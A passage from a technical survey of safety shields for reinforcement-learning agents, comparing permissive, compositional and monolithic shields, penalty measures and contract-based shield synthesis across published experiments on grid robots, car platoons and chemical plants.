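Dräger and colleagues tested the method on models with up to almost 100,000 states. The table compares the time to find an ordinary strategy with the time to find an optimal deterministic multi-strategy, using the solver Gurobi.

| Model | States | Requirement | One strategy (s) | Multi-strategy (s) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment | 34,953 | success ≥ 0.999 | 0.10 | 4.73 | 0.01 |
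| Android stock monitor | 23,137 | limit on response time | 0.93 | 47.62 | 0.0013 |
| Microgrid | 62,245 | deviation ≤ 0.1 | 5.64 | 19.40 | 52 |
| Microgrid | 62,245 | deviation ≤ 0.01 | 0.04 | 12.27 | 186 |
| Futures investor | 21,593 | profit ≥ 8.99 | 2.20 | 208.95 | 1 |
| Team formation | 96,666 | success ≥ 0.9999 | 0.83 | 3.84 | 0.89 |
| Sensor network | 1,240 | success ≥ 0.9999 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 2 |

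The investor model took over 50 times as long as the team model, although it has less than a quarter of the states, so state count alone does not predict the time. Dräger and colleagues attribute much of the running time to the number of controller actions, since each action adds a whole-number variable. Even the largest of these models is tiny compared with the billion-state models that ordinary zero-risk shield synthesis can handle.

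The penalties in different rows are not comparable, because each model sets its own penalties for blocked actions and some are static and others dynamic. In the microgrid model, where a household may deviate from an energy-saving protocol, lowering the permitted probability of deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 52 to 186. The investor's penalty of 1 means that after buying shares immediately, the investor can act freely and still make 90% of the maximum expected profit. In the cloud model, the low dynamic penalty means that the controller loses flexibility only in improbable runs.

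The randomised version nearly always hit the five-minute time limit. It finished only on a model with 49 states, where the penalty fell from 1.01 to 0.903. On a model with 481 states, the deterministic penalty was 19.13, and the randomised ones were 12.27, 9.12 and 17.18 for M = 100, 200 and 300. A finer M should never do much worse, so the time limit explains the 17.18.

If several actions in a state have no penalty for being blocked, the program needs to allow at most one of them. One of the paper's speed-ups therefore discards the rest, so the resulting shield may block harmless actions.

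### Weighing penalties against cost

A permissive shield may also let the agent take high-cost routes. Brihaye and Goeminne give each edge two numbers, the cost of using it and the penalty for blocking it. A multi-strategy then has a worst-case cost for reaching the target and a worst-case total penalty.

Suppose a robot can take one of three routes, which cost 4, 6 and 9, and blocking any route costs 1. (The numbers are invented.)

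| Routes allowed | Worst cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest only | 4 | 2 |
| Two cheapest | 6 | 1 |
| All three | 9 | 0 |

None of these options is better than another on both cost and penalty. Brihaye and Goeminne call this set the Pareto frontier. The designer can choose from it after seeing all the options, or rank the two criteria beforehand. If cost comes first, the robot is allowed only the lowest-cost route, whereas it is allowed all three if the penalty comes first.

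In an example from Brihaye and Goeminne, one multi-strategy guarantees a cost of at most 6 and a penalty of at most 12. It allows two moves at one position and one move at each of four others. They show that a low cost and a low penalty can conflict by comparing it with a variant that also allows a second move at one of those four.

To solve such games, they reuse the construction in which the controller picks a set and the opponent picks a move from it. Choosing the set adds to the penalty, and the opponent's move adds to the cost. Computing the whole Pareto frontier takes exponential time. Deciding whether some multi-strategy keeps both cost and penalty within given limits is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the criteria have a fixed ranking, the decision problem is in NP, because the best strategy then depends only on the current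 position. Without a ranking, the strategy may also have to depend on the cost and penalty accumulated so far.

### Why the agents' penalties do not add up

With several agents, adding up a penalty for each agent's mask can understate how many safe joint actions the shields block. Suppose two agents have five actions each, all 25 joint actions are safe, and each agent's shield blocks one action. With a penalty of 1 per blocked action, the sum is 2. But only 4 × 4 = 16 joint actions remain, so the shields block nine.

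Charging each agent for the joint actions that its own mask removes does not give nine either. Taken alone, each mask removes five, which makes ten, because the joint action that combines both blocked moves counts twice. In general,

joint penalty = penalty of mask 1 + penalty of mask 2 − price of the joint actions that both masks block.

With three agents, each mask alone removes 25 of the 125 joint actions. These losses add up to 75, but the three masks together remove 125 − 64 = 61.

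The sum is correct if the joint actions that both masks block add nothing to it. For example, when two robots stand on either side of one free cell, both masks may block the move into it. Each mask then removes four safe joint actions, and the only joint action that both remove is the collision. The total of eight is exact only because the collision counts as zero and is the whole overlap.

A fixed penalty per blocked action can't be summed across agents to give the number of joint actions removed, because that number depends on the other agent's mask. Blocking one of the first agent's actions removes five joint actions if the second agent has all five of its own available, but only one if the second agent has one left. Penalties measured in bits do add up across agents, but the penalty per action grows as more of an agent's actions are blocked. An agent's first blocked action adds log₂(5/4)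 ≈ 0.32 bits and its second adds log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42.

This also affects the algorithms. The controller in the reduction of Bouyer and colleagues can pick any set of joint actions, whereas separate masks can produce only rectangles. One can restrict its choice to rectangles, provided that every agent observes the whole state. For two agents with five actions each, this leaves 31 × 31 = 961 sets instead of 33.6 million. But the efficient methods no longer work. A joint action together with everything better than it need not form a rectangle, and going through each agent's actions one by one would require the fixed prices that don't exist. With four agents, there are already 923,521 rectangles in each state. (The restriction to rectangles is a derivation from the reduction and does not appear in the paper.)

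When agents have separate goals, their penalties need not be summed. In *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, Goeminne keeps a separate penalty for each player. Two combinations of multi-strategies in her example have penalties of (6, 0) and (1, 2). The second combination has the lower total but gives the second player a higher penalty.

### When a stricter shield pays less

Ranking shields by their worst-case play can put them in the wrong order. In the two-state example from the previous section, the compositional shield blocks ten safe joint actions in Near, while the stricter shield blocks five in Far, which keeps the robots out of Near.

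With a penalty of 1 for each blocked safe joint action, the worst play under the compositional shield stays in Near and incurs a penalty of 10 per step. Under the stricter shield, the worst play incurs only 5 per step, because the robots can never reach Near. Over ten steps from Far, the total penalty is 90 under the compositional shield and 50 under the stricter one.

Robots that choose at random among the permitted joint actions spend about 21% of their time in Near, so their average penalty per step would be 2.1 under the compositional shield and 5 under the stricter one. The stricter shield now gives the larger penalty, as it should, which means that the worst-case play causes the reversal. Dräger and colleagues observed a related effect with dynamic penalties: allowing an action more often can raise the expected penalty if the action leads to states with high penalties.

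Static penalties don't involve worst-case play, but like plain averages, they depend on the choice of states. The compositional shield has a static penalty of 10. The stricter shield has a static penalty of 5, which rises to 20 if the engineer splits Far into four zones.

Raising the penalty for blocking the joint actions that lead into Near would also correct the order. At 3 each, the stricter shield's total penalty is 15 per step. But at 2 or less, its total is no worse than the compositional shield's, and the method doesn't determine which penalty is right. Dräger and colleagues advise choosing penalties by the relative importance of the actions, and they warn that the resulting totals are useful for comparing multi-strategies but need not mean anything in themselves.

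A designer may also be unable to penalise only the blocking of safe joint actions. Setting the penalty for unsafe ones to zero requires knowing which they are, and for a large team this requires the monolithic shield, which nobody can compute. Penalising every blocked joint action avoids the problem but makes the worst case even less reliable. The monolithic shield then receives a penalty of 7 per step in Near for blocking unsafe joint actions, while the stricter shield still receives 5. The stricter shield's permissiveness loss is therefore 5 − 7 = −2, even though it blocks a fifth of the safe joint actions in Far.

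## Experiments comparing compositional and monolithic shields

To measure what splitting a shield loses, researchers need both a monolithic and a compositional shield for the same system. A few groups have computed both and trained agents under each, but nearly all compared only the agents' rewards. Melcer and colleagues also counted the joint actions that each shield allows.

### One shield per grid block

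In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' comparison, two agents cross a grid map to their own targets. An agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for a collision, and gains 100 for reaching its target. The agents learn with CQ-learning, in which each agent learns on its own and takes the other into account only where it detects conflicts. On the same maps and with the same rewards, they train without a shield, with a monolithic shield or with a state-factored shield that has one component per block of nine cells. The table gives averages over ten runs, each evaluated after 1,000 training episodes with 5% random actions.

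| Map | Reward, no shield | Reward, monolithic | Reward, state-factored | Steps, monolithic | Steps, state-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

Neither shield allowed a collision, while the unshielded agents averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that the two shields lead to policies of similar quality, and that switching between components sometimes delays the agents. However, the state-factored shield did worse than the monolithic one on all four maps, in both reward and steps. If the shields were equally good, the state-factored one would do worse on every map only one time in 16. The evaluation results include no measure of spread, so the gap on a single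 map can't be tested.

Delay alone cannot explain the MIT result. Agents under the state-factored shield took 1.6 more steps, which lowers the reward by about 1.6 points, but they earned 36 points less. The rest could come from hitting walls or, if the reported reward includes them, from the shield's punishments for unsafe proposals. The published averages do not separate these losses.

The experiment did not count permitted actions, but its design indicates where the compositional shield would permit fewer. A component controls every agent in its block, so away from the borders it should forbid no more than the monolithic shield does. But in a three-by-three block, only the centre cell is away from the borders. An agent in any of the other eight cells may be one move away from another component and may have to wait.

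The tests with four agents used a different learning algorithm and blocks of 25 positions. They compared the state-factored shield only with no shield, not with a monolithic one. In one test, where the agents cross paths, the shielded and unshielded agents earned comparable rewards, but the unshielded ones collided 207 times in 20,000 training episodes.

### Growing a rectangle from one safe joint action

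Because Melcer and colleagues derive their separate masks from a monolithic shield, they can't avoid the cost of computing it, but they always have an exact reference. For each shield state and each observation the agents can make there, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks any safe joint action and gives each agent a mask containing only its own part of it.
2. It takes the agents in turn and tries to add each of an agent's remaining actions to that agent's mask.
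3. For each candidate, it lists the new joint actions that would become possible, given the masks so far. It accepts the candidate only if all of them are safe.
4. It also rejects the candidate if the agents could no longer work out the next shield state from their next observation.

Suppose robot 2 stands diagonally up and to the right of robot 1. Two of the 25 joint actions are unsafe because the robots collide if robot 1 moves right while robot 2 moves down, or if robot 1 moves up while robot 2 moves left. The algorithm starts with both robots staying where they are. It considers robot 1 first and allows all five of its actions, since each is safe while robot 2 stays. It then allows robot 2 to stay, move up or move right, which are safe whatever robot 1 does. It excludes moving left because robot 1 may move up, and moving down because robot 1 may move right. The masks therefore permit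 5 × 3 = 15 of the 23 safe joint actions.

A slightly larger rectangle of 16 joint actions remains if the shield stops robot 1 from moving right and robot 2 from moving left, leaving each with four actions. The algorithm misses it because it fills robot 1's mask before processing robot 2. Melcer and colleagues suggest randomly changing the order of the agents from state to state, which distributes priority more evenly but does not find the larger rectangle here.

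The check in step 4 can reject a safe action. In the paper's example, which has two agents with three actions each, the algorithm rejects one of agent 2's actions because it would make two different shield states possible after the same observation. The finished masks contain two actions per agent. Two more steps turn the masks into a separate shield for each agent.

### What the masks keep

Melcer and colleagues first applied the method to the same four maps, again with two agents. The monolithic shield tracks only the agents' positions relative to each other, so one shield works on all four maps. Computing it took about five minutes on a laptop, and cutting it down took less than 30 seconds.

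The monolithic shield allows an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per shield state, and the separate masks allow 22.07. The split therefore removes 5.3% of the safe joint actions and raises the average number of blocked joint actions per state from 1.70 to 2.93, an increase of 72%.

These are plain averages over states, so the positions where nothing can go wrong dilute the loss. The next table shows what the collision rule implies for two robots on an open floor if every move succeeds and the algorithm starts with both robots staying. (The counts are a derivation and do not appear in the paper, whose model may treat failed moves differently.)

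| Position of robot 2 | Safe joint actions | Kept by separate masks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 22 | 16 | 27% |
| Diagonal | 23 | 15 | 35% |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 24 | 20 | 17% |
| Anywhere else | 25 | 25 | 0% |

Only twelve relative positions fall into the first three rows. In a task that keeps the robots close together, their loss would be several times the average.

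The second test adds momentum. Two particles start nine cells apart in each direction and earn 100 points for reaching the mirror image of that position. They must never collide or get more than ten cells apart in either direction. Each move adds to the previous one, so the shield has to act well before a collision. The monolithic shield allows 21.67 joint actions on average, and the separate masks allow 20.81, which is 4.0% fewer.

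### What the agents earned

For the maps, Melcer and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each combination of state and action. They did ten runs per setting, each lasting 2.5 million steps. The two shielded versions differed only in the shield. Both shields replaced unsafe actions, and the agent lost 10 points for each one it proposed. The table shows the average return and its standard error, which indicates how far the average might be off by chance. The last column divides the gap by the gap's standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

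| Map | Starts | Monolithic | Decentralised | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| MIT | fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon | fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | −7.0 | 1.2 |
| SUNY | fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | +3.3 | 2.2 |
| ISR | random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| MIT | random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | +0.6 | 2.1 |
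| Pentagon | random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | −8.1 | 2.3 |
| SUNY | random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | −5.0 | 2.9 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither shield consistently performs better, because the best agent is generally within the margin of error. Their results support the conclusion, but the gaps exceed the margin of error more often than this suggests. The decentralised shield did better in two settings and worse in six, and the four gaps larger than two standard errors are split evenly between the two shields. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 20, but here it occurs in four of eight. Still, none of the four gaps is convincing alone, because ten runs are few and making eight comparisons raises the odds that at least one large gap is due to chance.

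Averaged over all eight settings, the decentralised shield scored about 2.5 points lower, with a standard error of about 1, which suggests a small real loss. Most of the loss comes from the Pentagon map. Without it, the average gap is 0.75 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

The Pentagon results also have unusually large standard errors under the decentralised shield. For fixed starts, nine runs at 88 points and one run at 28 would give an average of 82.0 with a standard error of 6.0, almost exactly the published figures. If that is what happened, the shield hardly affected most runs and occasionally caused one to fail. The published averages are not enough to confirm this.

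The same pair of shields was used on every map, so the share of joint actions lost was always 5.3%. Return with the decentralised shield nevertheless ranged from 8.1 points below to 3.3 points above return with the other shield. The share of actions lost therefore does not by itself predict how a shield affects a learning agent's return.

In the momentum task, Melcer and colleagues used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. One version lets the agents observe their relative position and speed, and the other lets them observe only their position.

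| Observed | Starts | Monolithic | Decentralised | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 |
| Position only | random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 |
| Position and speed | fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 |
| Position and speed | random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |

With full information, the two shields gave indistinguishable results. With positions only, agents using the shield that blocks more earned 9.7 points more from random starts and 11.9 more from fixed starts. The random-start gap is the clearest difference in the study, at 4.4 standard errors with 50 runs per setting. The fixed-start gap is less certain, at 1.9 standard errors.

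One possible reason is how the shields replace actions. A monolithic shield checks the joint action, so whether it allows an agent's move can depend on what the other agent proposed at the same time. A decentralised shield's decision depends only on the agent's own proposal and the shield state. An agent that already lacks information about speed may find it easier to learn with a decentralised shield. Melcer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

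### Merging shields at the borders

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) start from the waiting at block borders in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield. They attribute this waiting to the lack of communication between the shield's components.

Their remedy is to let the shields move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that controls them jointly, which removes the border between them. When the agents move apart, the merged shield splits again to save computation. A shield also needs recomputing when its agent tries to leave the area the shield covers or when its k steps are over.

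This requires computing shields while the agents are running. Xiao and colleagues make that possible by adding a clock to the safety game, so the controller wins if nothing unsafe happens within k steps. Because the game covers only the near future, its size does not depend on the size of the map.

The shorter horizon also weakens the safety guarantee. Every state from which the controller can stay safe forever is also safe for k steps, but the reverse does not hold. If a vehicle needs four steps to stop and k is 2, the shield may let it drive towards a wall until it can no longer stop in time. A k-step shield can therefore allow more than the monolithic shield because it guarantees less. This hardly matters in a grid world, where an agent can always stay where it is. Xiao and colleagues prove that each shield keeps its agents safe while it is in use, but they do not prove that the next shield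 always has a safe action to start from.

Their grid-world experiment places four agents on each map, with known dynamics and five runs per method. It compares CQ-learning with dynamic shields, with a state-factored shield and with no shield. No agents collided in either shielded version. The agents with dynamic shields earned more reward and reached their targets in fewer steps than those with the state-factored shield, and eventually did about as well as the unshielded agents. Since the learning algorithm and maps were the same, this is good evidence that the borders caused some of the loss.

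The size of the loss remains unclear. Xiao and colleagues chart the highest reward and the lowest number of steps, which describe the best episodes rather than typical ones. They did not count permitted actions or compare their results with a monolithic baseline. They write that monolithic shielding fails even for two agents, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed a monolithic shield for two agents and failed only with more. With four agents, computing a monolithic shield was probably infeasible anyway.

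In a second set of tests, up to twelve agents move in continuous space with momentum. These tests compare dynamic shields with control barrier functions, which limit each control input so that the system stays inside a safe set. Neither method had collisions. In a task where the agents spread out over targets, dynamic shields scored −77 and barrier functions −75 with four agents. With twelve agents, the scores were −129 and −138. Xiao and colleagues take the widening gap as a sign that their shields interfere less as teams grow. But the scores varied by about 10 points between test runs, and a difference in reward between two safety methods does not show which of them blocks more.

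### Component shields for an agent with limited sight

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split a single agent's shield into parts. The agent doesn't know exactly which state it is in, so its shield has to track the set of all states it could be in. This makes a monolithic shield hard to compute. A model with 65 states has 2⁶⁵ − 1 such sets, about 37 billion billion, although most of them never occur.

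In the paper's running example, an agent moves through an eight-by-eight grid with five traps. Each move takes it one cell or, with a small probability, two. It observes only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. Carr and colleagues divide the grid into quadrants and compute a shield for each. Each shield tracks the agent's possible positions within its quadrant, and the agent may take an action only if all four shields allow it.

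They tested the method on this task and three others, using the same synthesis tool for both kinds of shield. One task is to reach a door while a faster robot gives chase, and another is to intercept a robot before it escapes. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task and grid size | States in full model | Monolithic (s) | Components (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, 6 | 37 | 1 | 2 |
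| Traps, 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Traps, 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
| Escape, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Escape, 10 | 16,391 | timed out | 1,609 |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

Splitting the problem brought no gain on the smallest grid. On larger grids it was several times faster, and it produced shields where the monolithic method ran out of time. Carr and colleagues claim that it handles environments two orders of magnitude larger. But where the table gives the full model's size, the largest model solved with splitting was between 1.6 and 5 times as large as the largest solved without it.

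The agents learned with several standard deep learning algorithms. Unshielded agents violated the specification 3,153 times during learning and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield never did. During learning, 90% of runs succeeded under the monolithic shield and 75% under the compositional shield. After learning, 95% succeeded under both. Carr and colleagues report no spread for these percentages.

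Carr and colleagues never compared how many actions the two shields allow, and the lower success rate during learning with the compositional shield does not show which allows more. The specification requires the agent to reach a goal as well as avoid traps. A monolithic shield steers the agent towards the goal, whereas a component whose region does not contain the goal only has to get the agent to a neighbouring region. An agent under the compositional shield may therefore have more freedom to wander and fail to reach the goal within the 100 steps of an episode. Carr and colleagues note that the components do less to ensure that the agent reaches the goal during learning, which fits this explanation.

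The treatment of borders may also make the components too permissive. By the paper's definition, a component treats the cells just outside its region as end points, which are safe unless the specification names them as unsafe. It could therefore let the agent cross into a cell that is not itself a trap but from which every continuation risks hitting one. The monolithic shield would forbid this crossing, so fewer successful runs need not mean fewer permitted actions. The agents in the experiments never violated the specification.

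### Two comparisons from 2026

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) also covers local shields for agents that see only part of the system. An engineer writes a short description of the states that the system may enter next, and a compiler turns it into one shield per agent. Each shield tracks the situations that fit its agent's observations and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

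Yang and Yoshida compare two descriptions of the same safety rule, that no two agents may occupy the same cell. The conservative version permits the same moves in every situation, so those moves have to be safe from every position, which often forces the agents to stay where they are. The permissive version has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so the moves only have to be safe from positions that give the same observations. The table gives results for agents that choose at random among their permitted actions, which tests the shield separately from learning.

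| Grid | Agents | Sight (cells) | Shield | Collision | No action left | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | – | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 2 | conservative | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 0 | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 1 | conservative | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 1 | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
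| 4 × 4 | 3 | 2 | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Agents had no collisions under either of two local shields for the same rule, but they reached their targets in 5.1% of runs with one and 92.9% with the other. The choice of split can therefore matter far more than the choice between split and monolithic shields did in the earlier experiments. When agents can see only a short distance, however, the permissive shield can lead them into situations where it allows no action.

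The experiments include no monolithic baseline, so the remaining gap to the best possible shield is unknown. The baseline would have been easy to compute, because the 4 × 4 grids have nine obstacles and three agents can be placed on the seven free cells in only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways.

Adalat and colleagues compare a monolithic shield, ordinary separate masks, and masks based on contracts between the agents on six benchmarks. On the three where ordinary masks can guarantee the specification, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary masks and nearly as much as agents with the monolithic shield. Ordinary masks fail altogether on the other three, so an average over only the benchmarks where they work would leave out the largest losses.

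This comparison changes both the shield and the policy structure. Under the monolithic shield, a single central policy chooses the joint action, whereas the agents with masks have separate policies. Choosing jointly makes coordination easier with or without a shield, so part of the reward gap may not come from blocked actions. Adalat and colleagues reasonably describe the central version as an upper reference for reward. Their curves show only reward, although the paper also defines a measure of permissiveness.

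### No reference for large systems

For each study with both kinds of shield, the next table lists the largest systems with published results and the systems where only the compositional shield was available.

| Study | Both shields | Compositional shield only | Counted permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | 2 agents | 4 agents | no |
| Melcer and colleagues | 2 agents | none, as the method needs the monolithic shield | yes |
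| Carr and colleagues | 1 agent, 10,368 states | 1 agent, 49,235 states | no |

The only direct counts of joint actions lost, 5.3% and 4.0%, come from pairs of agents that are usually some distance apart. Losses are probably larger in a crowded system, because ten robots form 45 pairs, any of which may get in each other's way, and the fractions of safe joint actions kept in separate places multiply. On the open floor, two adjacent robots keep 16 of 22 safe joint actions, or 73%. Three such pairs, too far apart to affect each other, keep 16³ of 22³ (4,096 of 10,648), or 38%.

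The effect on reward may grow much more slowly. The robots in each pair still have 16 joint actions, and nothing that happens in one pair changes what the others can do. In a narrow corridor shared by all six robots, however, one robot that has to wait can hold up the rest. Two agents cannot form such a queue, and queues are where the border rule of a state-factored shield has the most moves to block.

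## Assumptions and contracts that restore blocked actions

Separate shields block many safe joint actions only because each shield must guarantee safety even if the other agents act in the worst possible way. Engineers can reduce this loss by forbidding one agent certain actions. That agent's own shield enforces the restriction, so engineers can compute the other agents' shields on the assumption that it holds. The agents still exchange no messages at run time.

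The worst-case masks of the two robots at the doorway allow only (0,0), so both wait. If robot 2 is guaranteed to always choose 0, its own mask stays at {0}, and robot 1's mask grows to {0,1}. The joint action with the highest team reward, (1,0), becomes available again.

This promise doesn't restrict robot 2 any further, because its worst-case mask already contained only 0. In general, for a single step, an action in a worst-case mask is safe whatever the others do. One agent can therefore promise to stay within its mask without losing any actions, and the others can then choose freely. With ten agents and a rule that not all may choose 1, one such promise raises the number of permitted joint actions from 1 to 512. If the rule is instead that at most one may choose 1, the worst-case masks are empty. Nine agents then have to promise 0 before the tenth may choose 1, which leaves the team with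 two joint actions.

Robot 2's promise still blocks the joint action (0,1), which the monolithic shield allows. A promise may also last much longer than the danger. "Always 0" keeps robot 2 out of the doorway even when robot 1 is nowhere near it. In Adalat and colleagues' environment with doors and plates, the ordinary shields do not restrict the two plate holders at all. Under the contract, a holder that has stepped onto its plate has to stay there until the runner reaches the goal, which can rule out four of its five moves at every step. The team gains a great deal from the contract because the holders have nothing more useful to do in this task, but holders with tasks of their own would lose more.

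### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute shields from promises in a fixed order. An engineer gives each agent a local requirement, and together these have to imply the global one. The synthesis then goes through the agents in turn:

1. The first agent's shield has to keep its requirement whatever the other agents do.
2. For each later agent, the method removes from the model all behaviour that would break the promises of earlier agents.
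3. It computes that agent's shield in the remaining model, using only the variables the agent can observe. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe.

The order prevents circular reasoning. Suppose each robot at the doorway guarantees that there will be no collision, and each shield assumes the other robot's guarantee. In robot 1's model, collisions no longer happen, so its shield lets it go through. Robot 2's shield does the same, and the robots collide.

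Brorholt and colleagues' car platoon shows that a shield may not exist at all without a guarantee from another car. The platoon follows an uncontrolled lead car, and any two cars that touch come to a standstill. A car in the middle can't prevent the car behind from hitting it, and once it is at a standstill, it can't control the gap in front. No local shield can therefore keep that gap within the limits, even if the car can see the gap behind.

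The solution is for the car behind to guarantee that it won't hit the car in front. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so it can guarantee this unconditionally. The next car relies on that guarantee and gives the same one to the car ahead of it, and so on up the platoon. These guarantees add no new requirements, because every car must already keep a gap above 0.

These promises let each car's shield ignore the cars further back, so the separate shields took seconds to compute, while the monolithic one took over an hour. Brorholt and colleagues had both kinds of shield for the version with a 50-metre limit and could have counted the joint actions each allows, but they report only the computation times.

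In the paper's other case study, the guarantees do add restrictions. Ten chemical production units pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, since its single outside supplier may deliver less than its consumer draws. Every unit must therefore guarantee that it never runs empty, although the original requirement allowed eight of them to do so. Computing the shields took less than a second, while computing a monolithic shield was infeasible.

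### What the platoon's promises leave blocked

The promise from the car behind makes a shield possible but does not restore every safe action. Suppose two controlled cars drive at 10 m/s with a gap of 1 metre, and the front one has plenty of road ahead. Each second, each car can slow down by 2 m/s, coast or speed up by 2 m/s. If the rear car coasts while the front car brakes, the gap closes by 1 metre and they touch. The pair is safe whenever the rear car's acceleration is no greater than the front car's, which is true for six of the nine joint actions.

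| Promise by the front car | Rear car's mask | Front car's mask | Safe joint actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | brake | all three | 3 of 6 |
| not to brake | brake, coast | coast, speed up | 4 of 6 |
| to speed up | all three | speed up | 3 of 6 |

(The counts follow from the platoon's rules and do not appear in the paper.) If the front car promises not to brake, its mask shrinks from three actions to two and the rear car's grows from one to two, so the team's allowed joint actions rise from three to four. If the front car promises to speed up, its mask shrinks to one action and the rear car's grows to three, so the total stays at three. No promise can restore all six, because the masks always form a rectangle.

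Such a promise also needs a condition, since the front car must be free to brake when the road ahead of it is short. The rear car cannot measure that distance, so its shield could not determine when the promise applies unless the car had another sensor.

### Trained in sequence under the same shield

Brorholt and colleagues trained agents for a platoon of ten cars, nine of them controlled. The agents are penalised by the sum of all the gaps over a 100-second episode, so they should follow closely. Brorholt and colleagues compared a single learner that picks a joint action for all nine cars with agents trained one after another. Training in sequence is possible because the promises ensure that no car can hit the one ahead, so a car's training does not depend on the cars behind it. Training can therefore run from front to back, the opposite of the order of the promises.

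Cars that chose permitted actions at random had an average cost of 71,871, or about 80 metres per gap. The joint learner, which chose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions, did only slightly better and did not improve with more training. The agents trained in sequence reached a cost as low as 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap.

All these agents used the same separate shields, so their costs can be used to compare ways of learning but not to measure the permissiveness loss. Measuring that loss would require also training the same learner under a monolithic shield, which nobody can compute for ten cars.

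Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents with no shield, using MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams. The best of these policies had a cost of 16,854, about 19 metres per gap. Its cars followed so closely that they risked a crash, so the difference from the shielded agents' 26,435 is not a fair measure of how much the shields reduce performance. Many of the unshielded policies had costs above 100,000, mostly because of penalties for safety violations. In the chemical plant, the agents trained in sequence had the lowest cost, at 172, compared with 292 for the joint learner and 291 for the best unshielded agents.

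### Promises that rely on each other

In the platoon, the front car relies on the rear car not to hit it. If the rear car also relied on the front car not to brake, a fixed order could not accommodate both promises. Adalat and colleagues allow this circular reliance. Their contract gives each agent one promise, written as a safety formula, and lets each agent rely on the promises of all the others.

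To avoid the fallacy at the doorway, they check the whole contract at once:

1. They translate each promise into an automaton that enters a bad state when the agent breaks the promise.
2. They combine the states of the environment with the states of all the automata.
3. Starting from all the combined states, they keep a state only if no promise is broken there and the agents have a non-empty rectangle of joint actions that all lead to states still in the set.
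4. They repeat this until nothing changes. The result is the rectangular winning region.

A contract is certified if its promises together imply the global specification and the starting state lies in this region. In each state, the shield then selects one suitable rectangle and gives each agent its side as a mask. If both robots at the doorway promise that there will be no collision, the rectangle {0,1} × {0,1} fails the check because it contains (1,1). The check accepts {0,1} × {0}, so one robot may go through.

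Letting agents choose actions separately does not by itself shrink the winning region. If their promises are no stricter than the global specification and each agent can work out its own mask, the rectangular winning region is the same as the monolithic one. Any loss of safe behaviour then comes from the choice of rectangles. Stricter promises may also remove states from the winning region.

### Choosing among certified contracts

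Adalat and colleagues build a library of contracts before training. A program combines short formulas, such as "always p" or "p at the next step", into candidate contracts and keeps only certified ones. The table shows how many candidates it checked for each of their six tasks. The last column counts the contracts they kept for training that are stricter than the global rule.

| Task | Global rule | Ordinary masks possible | Checked | Certified | Kept and stricter |
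|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | all gaps stay within limits | yes | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Trains on a single track | no train gets stuck | yes | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Collecting food | no failed attempt to load | yes | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Drawing paths on a grid | reserved routes stay clear | no | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Doors and plates | the runner can always get back | no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse robots | nobody blocks a robot with a requested shelf | no | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

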